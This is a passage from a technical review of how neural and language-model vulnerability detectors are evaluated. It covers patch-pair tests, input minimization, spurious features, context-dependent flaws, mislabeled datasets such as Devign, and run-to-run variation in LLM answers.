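The paper concludes that the models cannot distinguish vulnerable functions from their patches. That fits CoTexT, VulBERTa and PLBART, which scored close to 0.5, but not CodeBERT, which got at least 41% of the pairs backwards. CodeBERT changed its answer after the patch very often and flagged patched functions much more often than vulnerable ones. Reversing all its answers would have given an accuracy of 0.706 on pairs, but only 0.349 on the usual test.

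Risse and Böhme mention poor generalisation but don't explain the scores below 0.5. Chance doesn't explain them, since the test set has roughly 1,200 pairs and each model's standard error is at most about 1.4 points. The models may associate added code with vulnerability. Patches often add a check, and the label-preserving edits that reduced performance the most were those that inserted or reordered code.

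Risse and Böhme copied the vulnerable functions from Devign but extracted the patched ones from the repositories themselves, so the two halves of the dataset could also differ in layout. Layout alone is an unlikely cause, because adding whitespace or removing comments lowered the models' accuracy by about 1% or less. Extracting both versions again with the same tool would show whether the different origins matter.

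Training on pairs raised mean accuracy on pairs to 0.598, so these models classified both members correctly in at least 19.6% of the pairs. But it lowered accuracy on the usual test to 0.559. Risse and Böhme call the latter figure notably better than guessing, though always answering "clean" would score 0.54, so the models had learned almost nothing that carried over to the usual test.

### Language models and the "Semantic Trap"

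All six of these models predate the current general language models. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five newer models (two Qwen, one Llama and two DeepSeek), each with about seven or eight billion parameters. They wanted to know whether fine-tuning teaches a model to recognise flaws or only code that resembles flawed code. They call the second result the Semantic Trap.

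Researchers merged PrimeVul with two other collections of C and C++ functions and built two datasets from the result. Both contain the same 24,747 vulnerable functions. One adds 19,418 patched versions, and the other adds the same number of unrelated clean functions. Since the vulnerable functions are identical, any difference between the results from the two datasets must come from the non-vulnerable functions.

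Huang and colleagues trained every model on each dataset in two ways, either to give only the answer or to write out its reasoning first. GPT-5.4 wrote the examples of reasoning after seeing the correct label, the type of weakness and the programmer's commit message. They set aside a tenth of the commits for testing, so a function and its patch were never split between training and test data.

The next table shows recall minus the false alarm rate, in percentage points, calculated from their results. It gives the lowest and highest of the five models. Zero means that a model flags vulnerable and clean functions equally often. (On the patched data this is only approximately a − d, because some vulnerable functions have no patched partner.)

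| Clean functions in training | Clean functions in the test | Answer only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Unrelated | 49.7 to 62.5 | 24.4 to 37.1 |
| Unrelated | Patched | 1.7 to 3.4 | 3.3 to 5.9 |
| Patched | Patched | 5.2 to 11.4 | 3.1 to 6.6 |
| Patched | Unrelated | −3.4 to 2.2 | −1.0 to 4.6 |

Models that had learned from unrelated functions, without reasoning, flagged about 97% of the vulnerable functions and 94% to 95% of the patched ones. Their F1 on the patched data was 72% to 73%, the same as a detector would score by flagging every function.

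Huang and colleagues find that reasoning makes models more robust, citing a drop in Llama's false alarm rate on patched functions from 94.4% to 64.6%. But Llama's recall fell almost as much, from 97.0% to 69.4%, so the difference between the two rates grew only from 2.6 to 4.8 percentage points. Reasoning mostly made the models flag less code, both vulnerable and patched. When the training data contained patches, four of the five models distinguished vulnerable from patched versions less well with reasoning than without it.

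The reasoning models barely responded to the relevant change, although they look almost unaffected by irrelevant ones. After seven kinds of irrelevant rewrite, their F1 fell by little more than one point at most, and sometimes rose slightly. For the models that gave only an answer, F1 fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points.

Qwen3-8B can reason without extra training, so Huang and colleagues also tested it before fine-tuning. Its recall was 7 points higher than its false alarm rate on unrelated functions and 3 points higher than its false alarm rate on patched ones. Fine-tuning with reasoning raised these gaps to 34 and 6 points. Nearly all of the improvement was in telling vulnerable functions from unrelated code, which is also what most benchmarks measure.

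They had another language model read the reasoning given for the wrong answers and sort the errors into eight types. False alarms came mainly from mistakes about the order in which code runs and about library functions. For one of the Qwen models, those two types made up 50% of the false alarms on patched code but only 11% of the missed bugs. Missed bugs more often involved mistakes about the category of weakness or about code that runs in parallel. These results depend on one model's judgment of the written explanations, which may not describe what produced the answers.

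### When the patch changes more than the bug

Unlike the patch for `greet`, most real patches mix relevant and irrelevant edits. A programmer who fixes an overflow may also rename a variable, split a long line or improve an error message in the same commit.

The two versions have opposite correct answers, so a detector that gives both the same answer is wrong about one of them, whatever else the programmer changed. A detector that gets both right may have responded to the new error message, so a high score on pairs is less informative than a low one.

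A further experiment by Huang and colleagues provides some evidence on this. They paired every vulnerable function with its patched version and grouped the pairs by CodeBLEU, a measure of text similarity. Models that gave only an answer were 50.7% to 54.5% accurate on the most similar pairs and 58.5% to 64.1% accurate on the least similar ones they tested. For Qwen3-8B, a − d rose from 7.6 to 28.2 points. Bigger patches may help because they contain more irrelevant cues, or because a bigger fix is easier to see. Huang and colleagues point out that small patches are harder for human experts too. Across individual functions, the correlation between similarity and success was very weak, at no more than 0.074 in absolute value.

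A tester can check whether the detector responded to the fix or to the irrelevant changes by making a third version of the function with only the irrelevant changes. The detector should still flag this version. For small bugs, such as confusing `>=` with `>`, the tester can also apply only the fix or put the bug back.

A more serious problem arises when the commit touched a function that was never vulnerable. The edit then doesn't change the correct answer, and a detector that answers "clean" both times is right. Devign has wrong labels of this kind. Risse and Böhme checked 100 of its functions and confirmed a vulnerability in 68. But even if the other 32 were all clean, a perfect detector would still score 84% on their pairs, far above the score of any model in the table.

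### Deleting code until the prediction changes

Many bugs have no patch, but a tester can still check whether a detector's prediction depends on the bug by deleting parts of the function and seeing whether the prediction changes.

The procedure comes from delta debugging, which programmers use to shrink a large file that crashes a program. They delete pieces of the file for as long as the crash persists, until only the part that causes it is left. For a detector, the tester deletes pieces of the function for as long as the prediction persists:

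1. Cut the function into two parts and run the detector without each of them.
2. If the prediction holds without one part, throw that part away and start again with the rest.
3. If it holds without neither, cut the code into smaller parts and try those.
4. Stop when removing any single remaining piece changes the prediction.

Suppose a detector correctly flags `greet`. The tester deletes the last two statements, the copy and the greeting, and the detector still flags the function. The overflow is already gone, since nothing writes to `name` any more. The tester then deletes the call to `fgets`, and the answer again stays the same. What remains is

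```
void greet(void) {
    char line[64], name[16];
}
```

This function declares two arrays and does nothing with them. The detector was right about `greet`, but it would have given the same answer without the bug.

Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour applied this idea to method naming and variable misuse in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Through Program Simplification* (2021). They found that the programs often shrank to very small fragments before the prediction changed, and that models relied heavily on a few syntactic features. A small fragment is not necessarily a bad sign for these tasks, because a model needs little more than a statement such as `return this.size` to name the method that contains it.

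For vulnerabilities, the fragment either contains the bug or doesn't. Suneja and colleagues turned this into a score in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2021). Unlike ordinary recall, their signal-aware recall counts a flagged function only if the bug is still there after shrinking:

signal-aware recall = (flagged functions whose smallest fragment still contains the bug) / (all vulnerable functions)

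In experiments with three kinds of network, recall fell from the high nineties to below 60% under this measure, because many of the detections didn't depend on the bug.

One objection is that nobody writes functions like the shrunken `greet`. A detector trained on complete functions has had no similar examples, and a yes/no detector must give an answer even for a meaningless fragment. Shrinking also tries many fragments and keeps those that leave the prediction unchanged, so it will keep any that the detector flags by accident.

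A useful control is to shrink some clean functions to fragments of the same length and measure how often the detector flags these fragments. If it flags half of them, its answer for a fragment of `greet` means little. The tester can also accept only deletions after which the program still compiles, although the two unused arrays above would pass that check.

Even a clean result shows only that the detector can reach its answer without the bug. In the complete function, it may have used both the bug and the array declarations. The patch test avoids this weakness because it removes the bug and leaves the rest of the function in place. If the detector still outputs "vulnerable", the bug made no difference to its output on a function that a programmer wrote. The patch test is therefore better where a patch exists, and deletion can then show which other parts of the code were enough to produce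 that output.

### What the detectors used instead

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, looked for such features in the data behind VulDeePecker, an early neural detector. They used 39,757 snippets of code, 26% of which contained a vulnerability involving buffers. Of the 116 buffers of size 32, 115 were in clean snippets, as were 96 of the 100 buffers of size 1,024. Buffer size is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label in this dataset even though a program can overflow a buffer of any size.

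However, this artefact cannot explain much of VulDeePecker's performance. Sizes that reveal the label are rare, and 68% of the occurrences of the most common size, 100, are in clean snippets, slightly below the 74% of all snippets that are clean. VulDeePecker also replaces numbers with placeholders such as `INT0` and `INT1` before passing the code to the network, so the network never receives the exact size.

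Arp and colleagues therefore also examined the network by scoring how much each token contributed to a prediction, and listed the ten highest-scoring tokens in each snippet. `INT1` was on the list for 71% of the snippets and an opening bracket for 61%, though brackets are common in both vulnerable and clean code. Like code2vec's attention weights, these scores don't show what the network would have predicted without the token.

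A comparison with a much simpler model is more convincing. Arp and colleagues trained a linear classifier that takes only short runs of up to three tokens and ignores where they occur. At the same false alarm rate of 2.9%, it found 96.3% of the vulnerable snippets and VulDeePecker found 81.8%. The classifier cannot follow a value from one end of a snippet to the other, so a high score on this dataset is no evidence that a detector can. (The next section describes an even cruder classifier that only counts words.)

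Arp and colleagues also ran a deletion test that leaves complete programs behind. Their data came from a programming contest in which 204 people solved the same eight problems in C++. Most contestants paste a personal template into every solution, including helper code the solution never calls. When the researchers deleted the unused code from the test files, the accuracy of two systems that identify authors fell by 48%. The systems had relied heavily on the templates. When the systems were retrained on files without the unused code, their accuracy fell by only 6% to 7%, so the programs did contain other signs of who had written them.

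In *Neural Bug Finding*, Habib and Pradel (2019) trained a separate network for each of 20 kinds of warning from Error Prone, Google's rule-based bug finder for Java. Each network predicted whether Error Prone would issue the warning, given the first 50 tokens of a method. Habib and Pradel then read through the right and wrong predictions to see what the networks had learned.

One warning concerns code that converts text without naming a character encoding, often by calling `getBytes` on a string. The network learned to associate the word `getBytes` with the warning, and also flagged a method that called an unrelated `getBytes` on a programmer-defined type. Another warning concerns methods that override an inherited method without being marked as overrides. The network's input didn't show what a class inherits, but the network learned that methods called `toString` or `run` are usually overrides.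 Those two names account for 66,556 of the 268,304 examples of this warning. With the full training data, 80% of the methods the network flagged for this warning were correct, and it found 75% of the cases.

A third warning concerns Java methods named `equals`, which should take a parameter of type `Object`. Error Prone warns if the type is anything else, so changing that one word to or from `Object` is a label-inverting edit. The network missed a method that began `boolean equals(NodeAVL n)`, and Habib and Pradel suspect that about 132 training examples were too few to learn the distinction.

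The researchers expected the choice of clean examples to matter. A network trained to distinguish methods with confusing arithmetic expressions from randomly chosen clean methods may learn only that the buggy ones contain arithmetic. So for each buggy method, they looked for a clean one with similar tokens, as a rough substitute for the patched version. Training on these examples made the warnings more precise for most kinds of bug, but median recall fell to 81%, from 93% when the easier distinction was enough.

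Some label-inverting edits don't change the detector's input. Enlarging a buffer from 50 to 100 bytes can fix an overflow, but VulDeePecker replaces both numbers with the same placeholder. Habib and Pradel's most precise detector has the same limitation. It looks for double-checked locking, a way of creating a shared object that is unsafe in Java unless the programmer declares the field `volatile`. That declaration is outside the method, so the network never receives it and has to give the same answer before and after a programmer fixes the bug by adding `volatile`. Even so, 96% of the detector's warnings were correct, because the safe version hardly ever occurred in the data.

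## When a program has no single correct label

A test that rewrites a program and compares the predictions rests on a short argument:

1. The rewrite preserves the program's behaviour.
2. The correct answer depends only on the program's behaviour.
3. So the original and the rewritten program have the same correct answer.
4. So if the model gives them different answers, at least one of those answers is wrong.

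Checking the rewrites carefully can establish the first premise. The second is a claim about the task, so better rewrites can't make it true. It requires g(p) = g(q) whenever programs p and q behave alike, where g(p) is the correct answer for p. It also assumes that each program has a single correct answer, which can be determined from the code in the model's input. This assumption is reasonable for a question such as whether a function can return a negative number, but it often fails for the questions that researchers put to neural program analyzers.

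### Flaws that depend on the rest of the program

TensorFlow Lite, a library for running neural networks on small devices, has a function that divides an array into equal slices. Simplified, its central lines are

```
if (input_size % num_splits != 0) return ERROR;
slice_size = input_size / num_splits;
```

If `num_splits` is zero, the program crashes. These lines would be harmless if every caller checked the number first, but you can't tell from the function alone whether they do. Such a flaw is a context-dependent vulnerability, because whether it exists depends on how the rest of the program calls the function.

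Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, use this example to question how researchers evaluate vulnerability detectors. They surveyed 81 papers from leading conferences and journals between 2020 and 2024, and 88% pose the task as a yes/no question about a single function. They then drew 100 functions labeled vulnerable from each of three datasets: Devign, BigVul and DiverseVul. Two researchers spent more than 150 hours on these 300 functions and confirmed 151 as the source of a real vulnerability. None of the 151 could be identified as vulnerable from the function alone. Across the three datasets, 43% to 52% of cases depended on another function that the code calls, and 40% to 47% on the arguments that callers pass. Most of the rest involved type declarations, global variables or macros.

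Risse and colleagues also took 90 functions labeled secure and tried to invent a calling context that would make each one vulnerable, and they succeeded for 82. In total, 233 of the 241 functions (97%) cannot be classified as vulnerable or secure from their code alone.

The result for the secure functions is the weaker of the two. Almost any C function that follows a pointer will crash if someone passes it a null pointer, so a harmful context is easy to invent even if no programmer would write it. The 151 vulnerable functions don't have this problem, since their harmful contexts really existed. But they come from fixes to published open-source projects, so they may underrepresent flaws that are visible inside one function, like the overflow in `greet`, which programmers may catch before publishing the code.

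#### A classifier that counts words

If the functions don't contain the answer, the high scores of published detectors need another explanation. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only the number of times each word occurs in a function. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. The last column of the table is calculated from the share of vulnerable functions in each dataset.

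| Dataset and measure | Best published detector | Word counts only | Flagging every function |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul, F1 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Devign, F1 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Devign, accuracy | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| DiverseVul, F1 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

On BigVul, word counts alone come within ten points of the best detector, which is strong evidence that spurious features predict the labels. The F1 score on Devign is unimpressive, since flagging everything would score slightly higher. The 63% accuracy is more informative, because always answering "clean" would score only about 54%. On DiverseVul, word counts are nearly useless, so the best detector must have used something else.

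I don't think this evidence, including the DiverseVul row, supports Risse and colleagues' conclusion that spurious correlations are the only plausible explanation for the detectors' good performance. A function's code can make one label more likely even when it doesn't determine the label. If callers often forget to check a divisor, a detector that flags every unguarded division will beat chance without any information about the callers. It would be guessing about the context, but it would still pass most rewriting tests because the unguarded division remains after the rewrite.

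#### What missing context does to a test

A rewriting test can still reveal errors when the detector sees a function without the rest of its program. Let p be the function, T(p) the rewritten version, and C the rest of the program, so that the correct answer for p is g(p, C). The two versions behave the same for every input, so g(T(p), C) = g(p, C) for any C. A detector that changes its answer is therefore wrong about one of them. But the detector lacked the information it needed, so the test has exposed an inconsistent guess, not a failure to find a flaw that was visible in the input.

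The lack of a single correct label is a bigger problem for patch tests. The original TensorFlow function is safe for some callers and unsafe for others, and adding a check for zero would make it safe from this crash for every caller. A good detector given only the function should assign a lower probability of a vulnerability after the patch, but the usual scoring requires that probability to cross 0.5. It would be fairer to check whether the probability falls.

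### Labels that are wrong

Four teams have checked how many of the functions that Devign labels vulnerable really are vulnerable. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) reports the highest figure, and *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports the lowest.

| Audit | Functions checked | Really vulnerable | Treatment of unclear cases |
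|---|---|---|---|
| Croft and colleagues | 70 | 80% | Counted as vulnerable |
| Risse and Böhme | 100 | 68% | 9% left undecided, 23% not vulnerable |
| Risse and colleagues | 100 | 47% | Only the source of the flaw counts, not its callers |
| Ding and colleagues | 50 | 24% | Flaws spread over several functions don't count |

Much of the range from 24% to 80% comes from what the auditors counted as a vulnerable function, since sampling error cannot explain so wide a gap. Croft and colleagues checked whether the code was relevant to the reported flaw, but not whether anyone could exploit it. Ding and colleagues also audited VulnPatchPairs, whose vulnerable functions come from Devign, and judged 36% of the labels correct. Another 24% of the functions had changed in a security fix, but the flaw either spanned several functions or lay elsewhere. Counting those as vulnerable would raise the figure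 to 60%, close to Risse and Böhme's 68%.

Croft and colleagues checked only functions labeled vulnerable. Risse and colleagues mistakenly suggest that the check also covered functions labeled secure, whose labels are more often correct, and offer this as another reason for the gap between their own 47% and the 80%.

Some labels are wrong by any criterion. Devign's labels come from a search of commit messages for security-related words, followed by a manual review of the commits. But Risse and colleagues traced 54% of the wrong labels in their Devign sample to commits that did not fix a vulnerability. Another 38% were on functions that changed only as a consequence of the fix, for example callers that had to supply an extra argument to the repaired function. Croft and colleagues found that 54.3% of the labels they checked in BigVul were correct, and only 28.6% in D2A, which takes its labels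 from an analysis tool's warnings.

Better labels are possible. Ding and colleagues confirmed 94% of the labels they checked in SVEN, a small dataset that experts had labeled by hand. For PrimeVul, they labeled functions automatically under two strict rules. The first labels a function vulnerable only if the fix changed no other function, and the second relies on the description in a public vulnerability database. The first rule was right for 86% of the functions they checked, and the second for 92%.

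Yet even correct labels can contradict each other. Croft and colleagues found no wrong labels in a sample of Juliet, a collection of artificial test programs, but a quarter of Juliet's functions have an identical copy with the opposite label. Many are helper functions that write to memory without a check, which is dangerous only when the caller passes certain values. *R+R* (2025), a study of datasets for repairing vulnerabilities, gives two possible reasons for conflicting labels, which are that the categories overlap or that at most one label is right. In Juliet, there is a third reason, because both labels can be right, each for its own calling context. A model that receives only the function can't distinguish the copies, so it has to get one of them wrong.

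#### Do before-and-after comparisons tolerate wrong labels?

After finding the errors in Devign, Risse and Böhme wrote that they expected relative performance, such as accuracy before and after a rewrite, to "remain comparable". This is trivially true of the prediction change rate, which doesn't use labels. Whether it is true of a yes/no detector's accuracy depends on which labels are wrong.

A wrong label turns a real loss into an apparent gain, and a real gain into an apparent loss. Let e be the share of wrong labels, D₁ the true accuracy drop on functions with correct labels, and D₂ the true drop on the others. Then

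measured drop = (1 − e) × D₁ − e × D₂

If the rewrite does equal damage to both groups, so that D₁ = D₂ = D, the measured drop becomes (1 − 2e) × D. It has the right sign as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, but it is too small.

Risse and Böhme measured an average drop of 2.5 points on Devign, where 46% of the functions are labeled "vulnerable". The following estimates assume that all the other labels are correct. If 20% of the "vulnerable" labels are wrong, as in the audit by Croft and colleagues, e (the share of all labels that are wrong) is 9% and the true drop is about 3 points. If 76% are wrong, as in the audit by Ding and colleagues, e is 35% and the true drop is about 8 points.

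The measured change in accuracy can also have the wrong sign if correctly labeled and mislabeled functions respond differently to a rewrite. For example, a test set might have 1,000 functions, of which 240 are harmless but labeled vulnerable. After the rewrite, a detector gives 20 fewer correct answers on the other 760 and stops flagging 40 of the 240. It now gives 20 more correct answers overall, but 60 fewer of its answers match the labels, so its accuracy appears to fall by six percentage points.

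This worry is realistic because a detector learns from training data with the same kinds of errors. Croft and colleagues retrained a CodeBERT-based detector and tested it on the functions they had checked by hand. Of the functions it flagged in the Devign sample, 29% were not vulnerable, although only 20% of the sample was mislabeled. With 70 functions, this is weak evidence of a difference, but the detector clearly had not learned to avoid the mislabeled ones. So the assumption that wrong labels cancel out needs checking, at least by recomputing the drop on a sample with corrected labels.

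### Names as evidence of what the programmer meant

JavaScript's `setTimeout` expects a function to run and then the number of milliseconds to wait. Pradel and Sen (2018), in *DeepBugs*, found this call in the web framework Angular.js:

```
setTimeout(delay, fn);
```

The names show that the arguments are in the wrong order. DeepBugs represents each name as a vector, and names that appear in similar code get similar vectors. To find this kind of bug, it trains a small network on existing calls and on copies of them with two arguments swapped. Two other detectors look for wrong operators and wrong operands. Pradel and Sen inspected the 50 most confident warnings from each of the three detectors. Of the 150 warnings, 95 pointed to bugs and seven to working code that needed improvement, or 68% in total.

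If a tester renames `delay` to `var0` and `fn` to `var1`, the call is still wrong, but the names no longer reveal it. A detector that now reports nothing has missed a bug, so step 4 of the argument holds. But it is reasonable to be less confident with less evidence, and people respond in the same way. *Exploring and Lifting the Robustness of LLM-powered Automated Program Repair* (2024) uses renaming as a test, while noting that meaningless names make code harder for developers to understand and errors more likely.

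Sometimes a new name changes the correct answer as well:

```
int larger(int a, int b) { return a < b ? a : b; }
```

This function returns the smaller number. Judged on its own, it has a bug, but renaming it to `smaller` removes the bug without changing what it computes. The name is the only specification here, so two functions with the same behaviour can have different correct answers, and the second premise is false.

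Perfect stability under renaming is therefore not always desirable. Pradel and Sen point out that rule-based tools such as Error Prone mostly ignore names and give the same results when every name is meaningless. Such tools would pass any renaming test, but they miss bugs that can be found only from the names. DeepBugs uses names, but this also causes false alarms. In one case it flagged a correct addition because the programmer had called a number `each`. A clearer name might have removed the warning, and that change in prediction would have been an improvement.

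The result a tester should expect from renaming depends on the new name. If `delay` becomes `waitTime`, the evidence is much the same and the warning should remain. If it becomes `var0`, a drop in confidence is reasonable. If `delay` becomes `callback` and `fn` becomes `milliseconds`, the new names support the wrong reading, so this tests how easily someone could deceive the detector. A single figure for how often renaming changes the prediction combines these different cases.

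### Several good names for one piece of code

In *How Developers Choose Names*, Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues (2021) gave 234 students and professional developers short descriptions of programming situations and asked them to name variables, functions and data structures. Across 47 naming questions, the median probability that two people would choose the same name was 6.9%. Yet most people usually understood a name that someone else had chosen. *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (2024) repeated the experiment and got a median of 6.0%.

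If a method has several acceptable names, an analyzer can give the original and the rewritten version different names and be right both times. Step 4 then fails, even though the set of acceptable names hasn't changed. Some of the changes that Rabin and colleagues counted in code2vec's predictions may have been from one acceptable name to another. The experiments on people don't show how many, because the participants named things from a description, which leaves more choice than the body of an existing method does.

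The experiments also show that nearby words influence the names people choose. Most participants spoke both Hebrew and English, so the researchers could describe the same situation in either language. When the English description called a credit card's reward points "benefits", almost everyone used that word in the name. People who read the Hebrew description also chose "treat", "gift" and "bonus". A model may be influenced in a similar way if its suggestion changes when a tester renames a nearby variable.

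*Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* requires only that the outputs should not "substantially differ". This criterion allows some harmless changes, but it has the same weaknesses as the similarity measures.

### What a changed prediction still proves

In all the cases above, a tester can show without labels that a model's output depends on something other than the program's behaviour. This requires a correct rewrite and a model that gives the same output when run twice on the same input. The dependence may not be a fault, as the swapped arguments show.

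When a yes/no question has one correct answer for the program as a whole, a changed prediction means that exactly one of the two answers is wrong. If the answers differ in a share r of the pairs, at least r/2 of all the answers must be wrong. Hort and colleagues measured a change rate of 49% for vulnerability detectors, so at least 24.5% of the answers were wrong, regardless of the labels. The error rate can be much higher, since a detector can also be wrong about both versions.

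The tester needs a label or other evidence to find out which answer is wrong. The remedies below differ mainly in the evidence they supply.

### Making the question answerable

#### Preconditions and latent bugs

One remedy is to include a precondition, which states what the function may assume about its inputs. A tester can then keep the code the same and change only the precondition, asking first "Can this function crash if `num_splits` is at least 1?" and then "Can it crash if `num_splits` may be zero?" Considering only the division, the function's code is enough to show that the first answer is no and the second is yes. A detector that gives the same answer to both questions isn't using the precondition.

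Most projects don't state the precondition, so someone has to write it. A precondition also moves part of the problem to the function's callers. If the function may assume a positive number, a caller that passes zero is at fault, so the tester has to examine the callers to know whether the program is safe.

Risse and colleagues also cite the distinction between manifest and latent bugs from research on static analysis. A tool can report a manifest bug without any assumptions about the calling context, while a latent bug appears only under certain preconditions. The overflow in `greet` is manifest and the division by `num_splits` is latent. Limiting a test to manifest bugs would give single functions clear labels, but none of the 151 vulnerabilities would qualify. Counting latent bugs as vulnerabilities would also give clear labels, but the detector would have to flag most of the secure functions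 too.

#### A "cannot tell" answer

A detector could also give a third answer when a function doesn't contain enough information. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, note that an earlier benchmark, VulnSage, allows "not sure". They object that this option doesn't supply the missing context. That is true, but the option stops the scoring from rewarding lucky guesses.

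The difficulty is that a detector could always answer "cannot tell" and be right about nearly all the functions that Risse and colleagues studied. It would be perfectly stable and of no use. Testers therefore need to report how often a detector abstains. They should also separate a change from "vulnerable" to "clean", which is a contradiction, from a change to "cannot tell", which may only reflect lost evidence. (A later section covers training models to abstain.)

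#### Sets of accepted answers

For method names, a tester can replace the single correct name with a set G(p) of acceptable ones. The model passes if both f(p) and f(T(p)) belong to the set, even if they differ. The tester can build the set by asking many developers to name the same method, but the set will be incomplete. In the 2024 repetition of the naming experiment, between 40% and 90% of the names people gave for a variable were different from each other, so another participant could easily have added a new one.

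A name outside the set may therefore still be good. Human judges can decide such cases, and they need to look only at pairs where the prediction changed. If they don't know which name came from the original code, they can't favour it. Human judging is practical for a few hundred methods, but not for the millions in the large studies.

#### Benchmarks that supply the context

Since 2025, several benchmarks have added code from outside the function. Li and colleagues built CORRECT, which has 2,000 pairs of vulnerable and patched programs. It includes code such as the functions the target function calls and the declarations of its types. The best of the 13 language models they tested was right 67% of the time.

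In one of their examples, a function stored the length of a message in a variable that was too small for long messages, so it could reserve too little memory and then write past the end. The patch enlarged the variable. The function gets its memory from a helper called `erealloc`, which actually stops the program when it fails. GPT-4o didn't have the helper's code and flagged the patched version because a failed request might return a null pointer. GPT-4o's answer is wrong according to the label, but Li and colleagues consider its reasoning sound for the code it received.

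They also use another model to check whether the stated reason matches the real flaw. *DREA* (2026) does something similar with RepoPairBench, a set of Python vulnerabilities and their fixes, together with the projects they come from. Comparing reasons is also useful in a rewriting test. If a model labels both versions of a program "vulnerable" but attributes the flaw to a different line in each, comparing only the labels would count the model as stable.

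How a benchmark's builders select the context affects what it can measure. *VULPO* (2025) criticizes CORRECT for using the patch's location to choose the surrounding code, since nobody has that information when looking for an unknown flaw. It also objects to giving the vulnerable and patched versions the same context, because if the fix also changed a helper function, one version comes with the wrong helper. *VULPO* instead collects context separately for each version, including functions up to two calls away, along with macros, types and global variables.

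*From SFT to RL* (2026) repeats the criticism of CORRECT and adds that three other benchmarks, JitVul, ReposVul and SecVulEval, lack context for most of their samples. Yet *Antaeus* (2026) says ReposVul includes the full repository for every vulnerability. Both may be right, because a repository contains the relevant code without indicating where it is. As context, *From SFT to RL* extracts global variables, types, macros and the functions that the target calls. That could resolve the `erealloc` example, but not the division by `num_splits` or the many other flaws that depend on what callers pass.

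*Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) reports that simply adding more context does not solve the problem. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports that, on JitVul, agents that fetched callers and called functions were better at telling vulnerable code from its patched version, but models that couldn't fetch them often had higher F1 scores. A detector can raise its F1 score by flagging nearly everything, so how well it tells the two versions apart is the better guide here.

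A benchmark built around known flaws also provides little information about false alarms in other code. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) makes this objection to studies that extract only the code near a known vulnerability. For rewriting tests, a full repository also lets the tester change a caller and leave the function alone. If an attacker can control the number, removing a caller's check for zero makes the TensorFlow function exploitable. A detector that takes only the function as input has to give the same answer before and after this change.

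#### Inputs that crash the program

The strongest evidence that a program is vulnerable is an input that triggers the flaw. Risse and colleagues suggest that a detector could produce a test case that exploits the vulnerability in its real context, instead of answering yes or no. Anyone could then check the detector's finding by running the program on that test case.

Such an input also helps with the tests in this report, where a detector may answer "vulnerable" for the original program and "clean" for the rewritten one. If the input makes both programs write past the end of the same array, the second answer is wrong, and no expert has to decide the label. Running it on both programs also shows whether the rewrite preserved the flaw. Running it on a patched version shows whether the patch stops that attack.

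The input has to enter through the program's normal interface. A small test program could crash the TensorFlow function by calling it directly with zero, but this would show only that the function is unsafe for some caller, which was already clear from the code. Risse and colleagues propose a weaker alternative in which the detector generates an example program that makes the function vulnerable, and someone then has to compare it with the real program.

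Testers can only run code that compiles, and old commits often don't. Some flaws, such as a missing permission check, cause no crash, so the tester has to specify what counts as a violation. Testing can prove that a program is vulnerable with a single input, but it can't prove that the program is safe, even after many harmless runs. A "clean" label usually means only that nobody has found a flaw yet. Croft and colleagues found functions in BigVul that were labeled both clean and vulnerable. An earlier version of each had entered the dataset as clean before developers discovered the vulnerability.

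## Large language models asked to find bugs

A prompted language model receives instructions and code as a single text and replies in text. Before running the comparisons described so far, a tester has to decide how to word the question, how many times to ask it and how to turn each reply into a verdict.

### The question is part of the input

*SoK* uses a prompt that asks for a four-step analysis ending in "VULN: YES" or "VULN: NO", so a short script can extract the verdict. An earlier version didn't specify the form of the verdict, so GPT-4o had to interpret every reply. On the same functions, Llama 4 reached an F1 score of 0.617 with the fixed ending and 0.514 without it. The gap may come from the prompt's wording or from GPT-4o's reading of the replies, but in either case it is larger than the effect of many program rewrites.

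A tester should use exactly the same prompt for the original and the rewritten program, then repeat the experiment with a few other prompts. If a rewrite matters under only one wording, the result depends on the prompt as well as the code. The tester should also put refusals and replies that end before the verdict in a separate category, because counting them as "clean" would record a formatting problem as a missed bug.

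### How much answers vary on unchanged code

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next and usually draws one at random. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is, and near zero the model almost always takes the most probable token. Replies can still vary at that setting, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to differences in software and hardware. One different token early in an analysis can lead to a different conclusion. Some models, such as OpenAI's o3, don't allow a temperature of zero.

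Answers can vary widely between runs on identical code. *Adaptive Hierarchical Evaluation of LLMs and SAST tools for CWE Prediction* (2026) ran each model three times on the same code and asked for the type of weakness, as categorized in the public catalogue CWE. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave the same answer all three times for 81.87% of the samples in SVEN, a small hand-labeled dataset, while DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B did so for only 8.26% of those in another dataset, SecurityEval. Stronger products also varied in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), which tested real web plugins three times each. No model was fully consistent, and although Gemini came close, Claude and Codex did not.

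Some of a model's findings are much more repeatable than others. For *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the security company Snyk had models scan the same code five times and compared their findings with those of its own scanner. Of the 158 findings that matched the scanner's, 134 (84.8%) appeared in all five scans. Of the 161 that didn't match, only 22 (13.7%) appeared in all five, and 80 appeared once. From these counts, an unmatched finding in one scan has about a 46% chance of being absent from another scan of the same code. A tester who scanned once before rewriting the code and once after would report nearly half of the unmatched findings from the first scan as lost, even if the rewrite had no effect.

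### Separating the rewrite from the noise

A sound test measures the ordinary variation and subtracts it:

1. Fix the model version, the prompt, the settings and the surrounding code.
2. Run the model k times on the original program and k times on the rewritten one, alternating between them in case the provider changes the model during the experiment.
3. Calculate how often two runs on the original disagree (W), how often two runs on the rewritten program disagree (W′), and how often a run on one disagrees with a run on the other (B).
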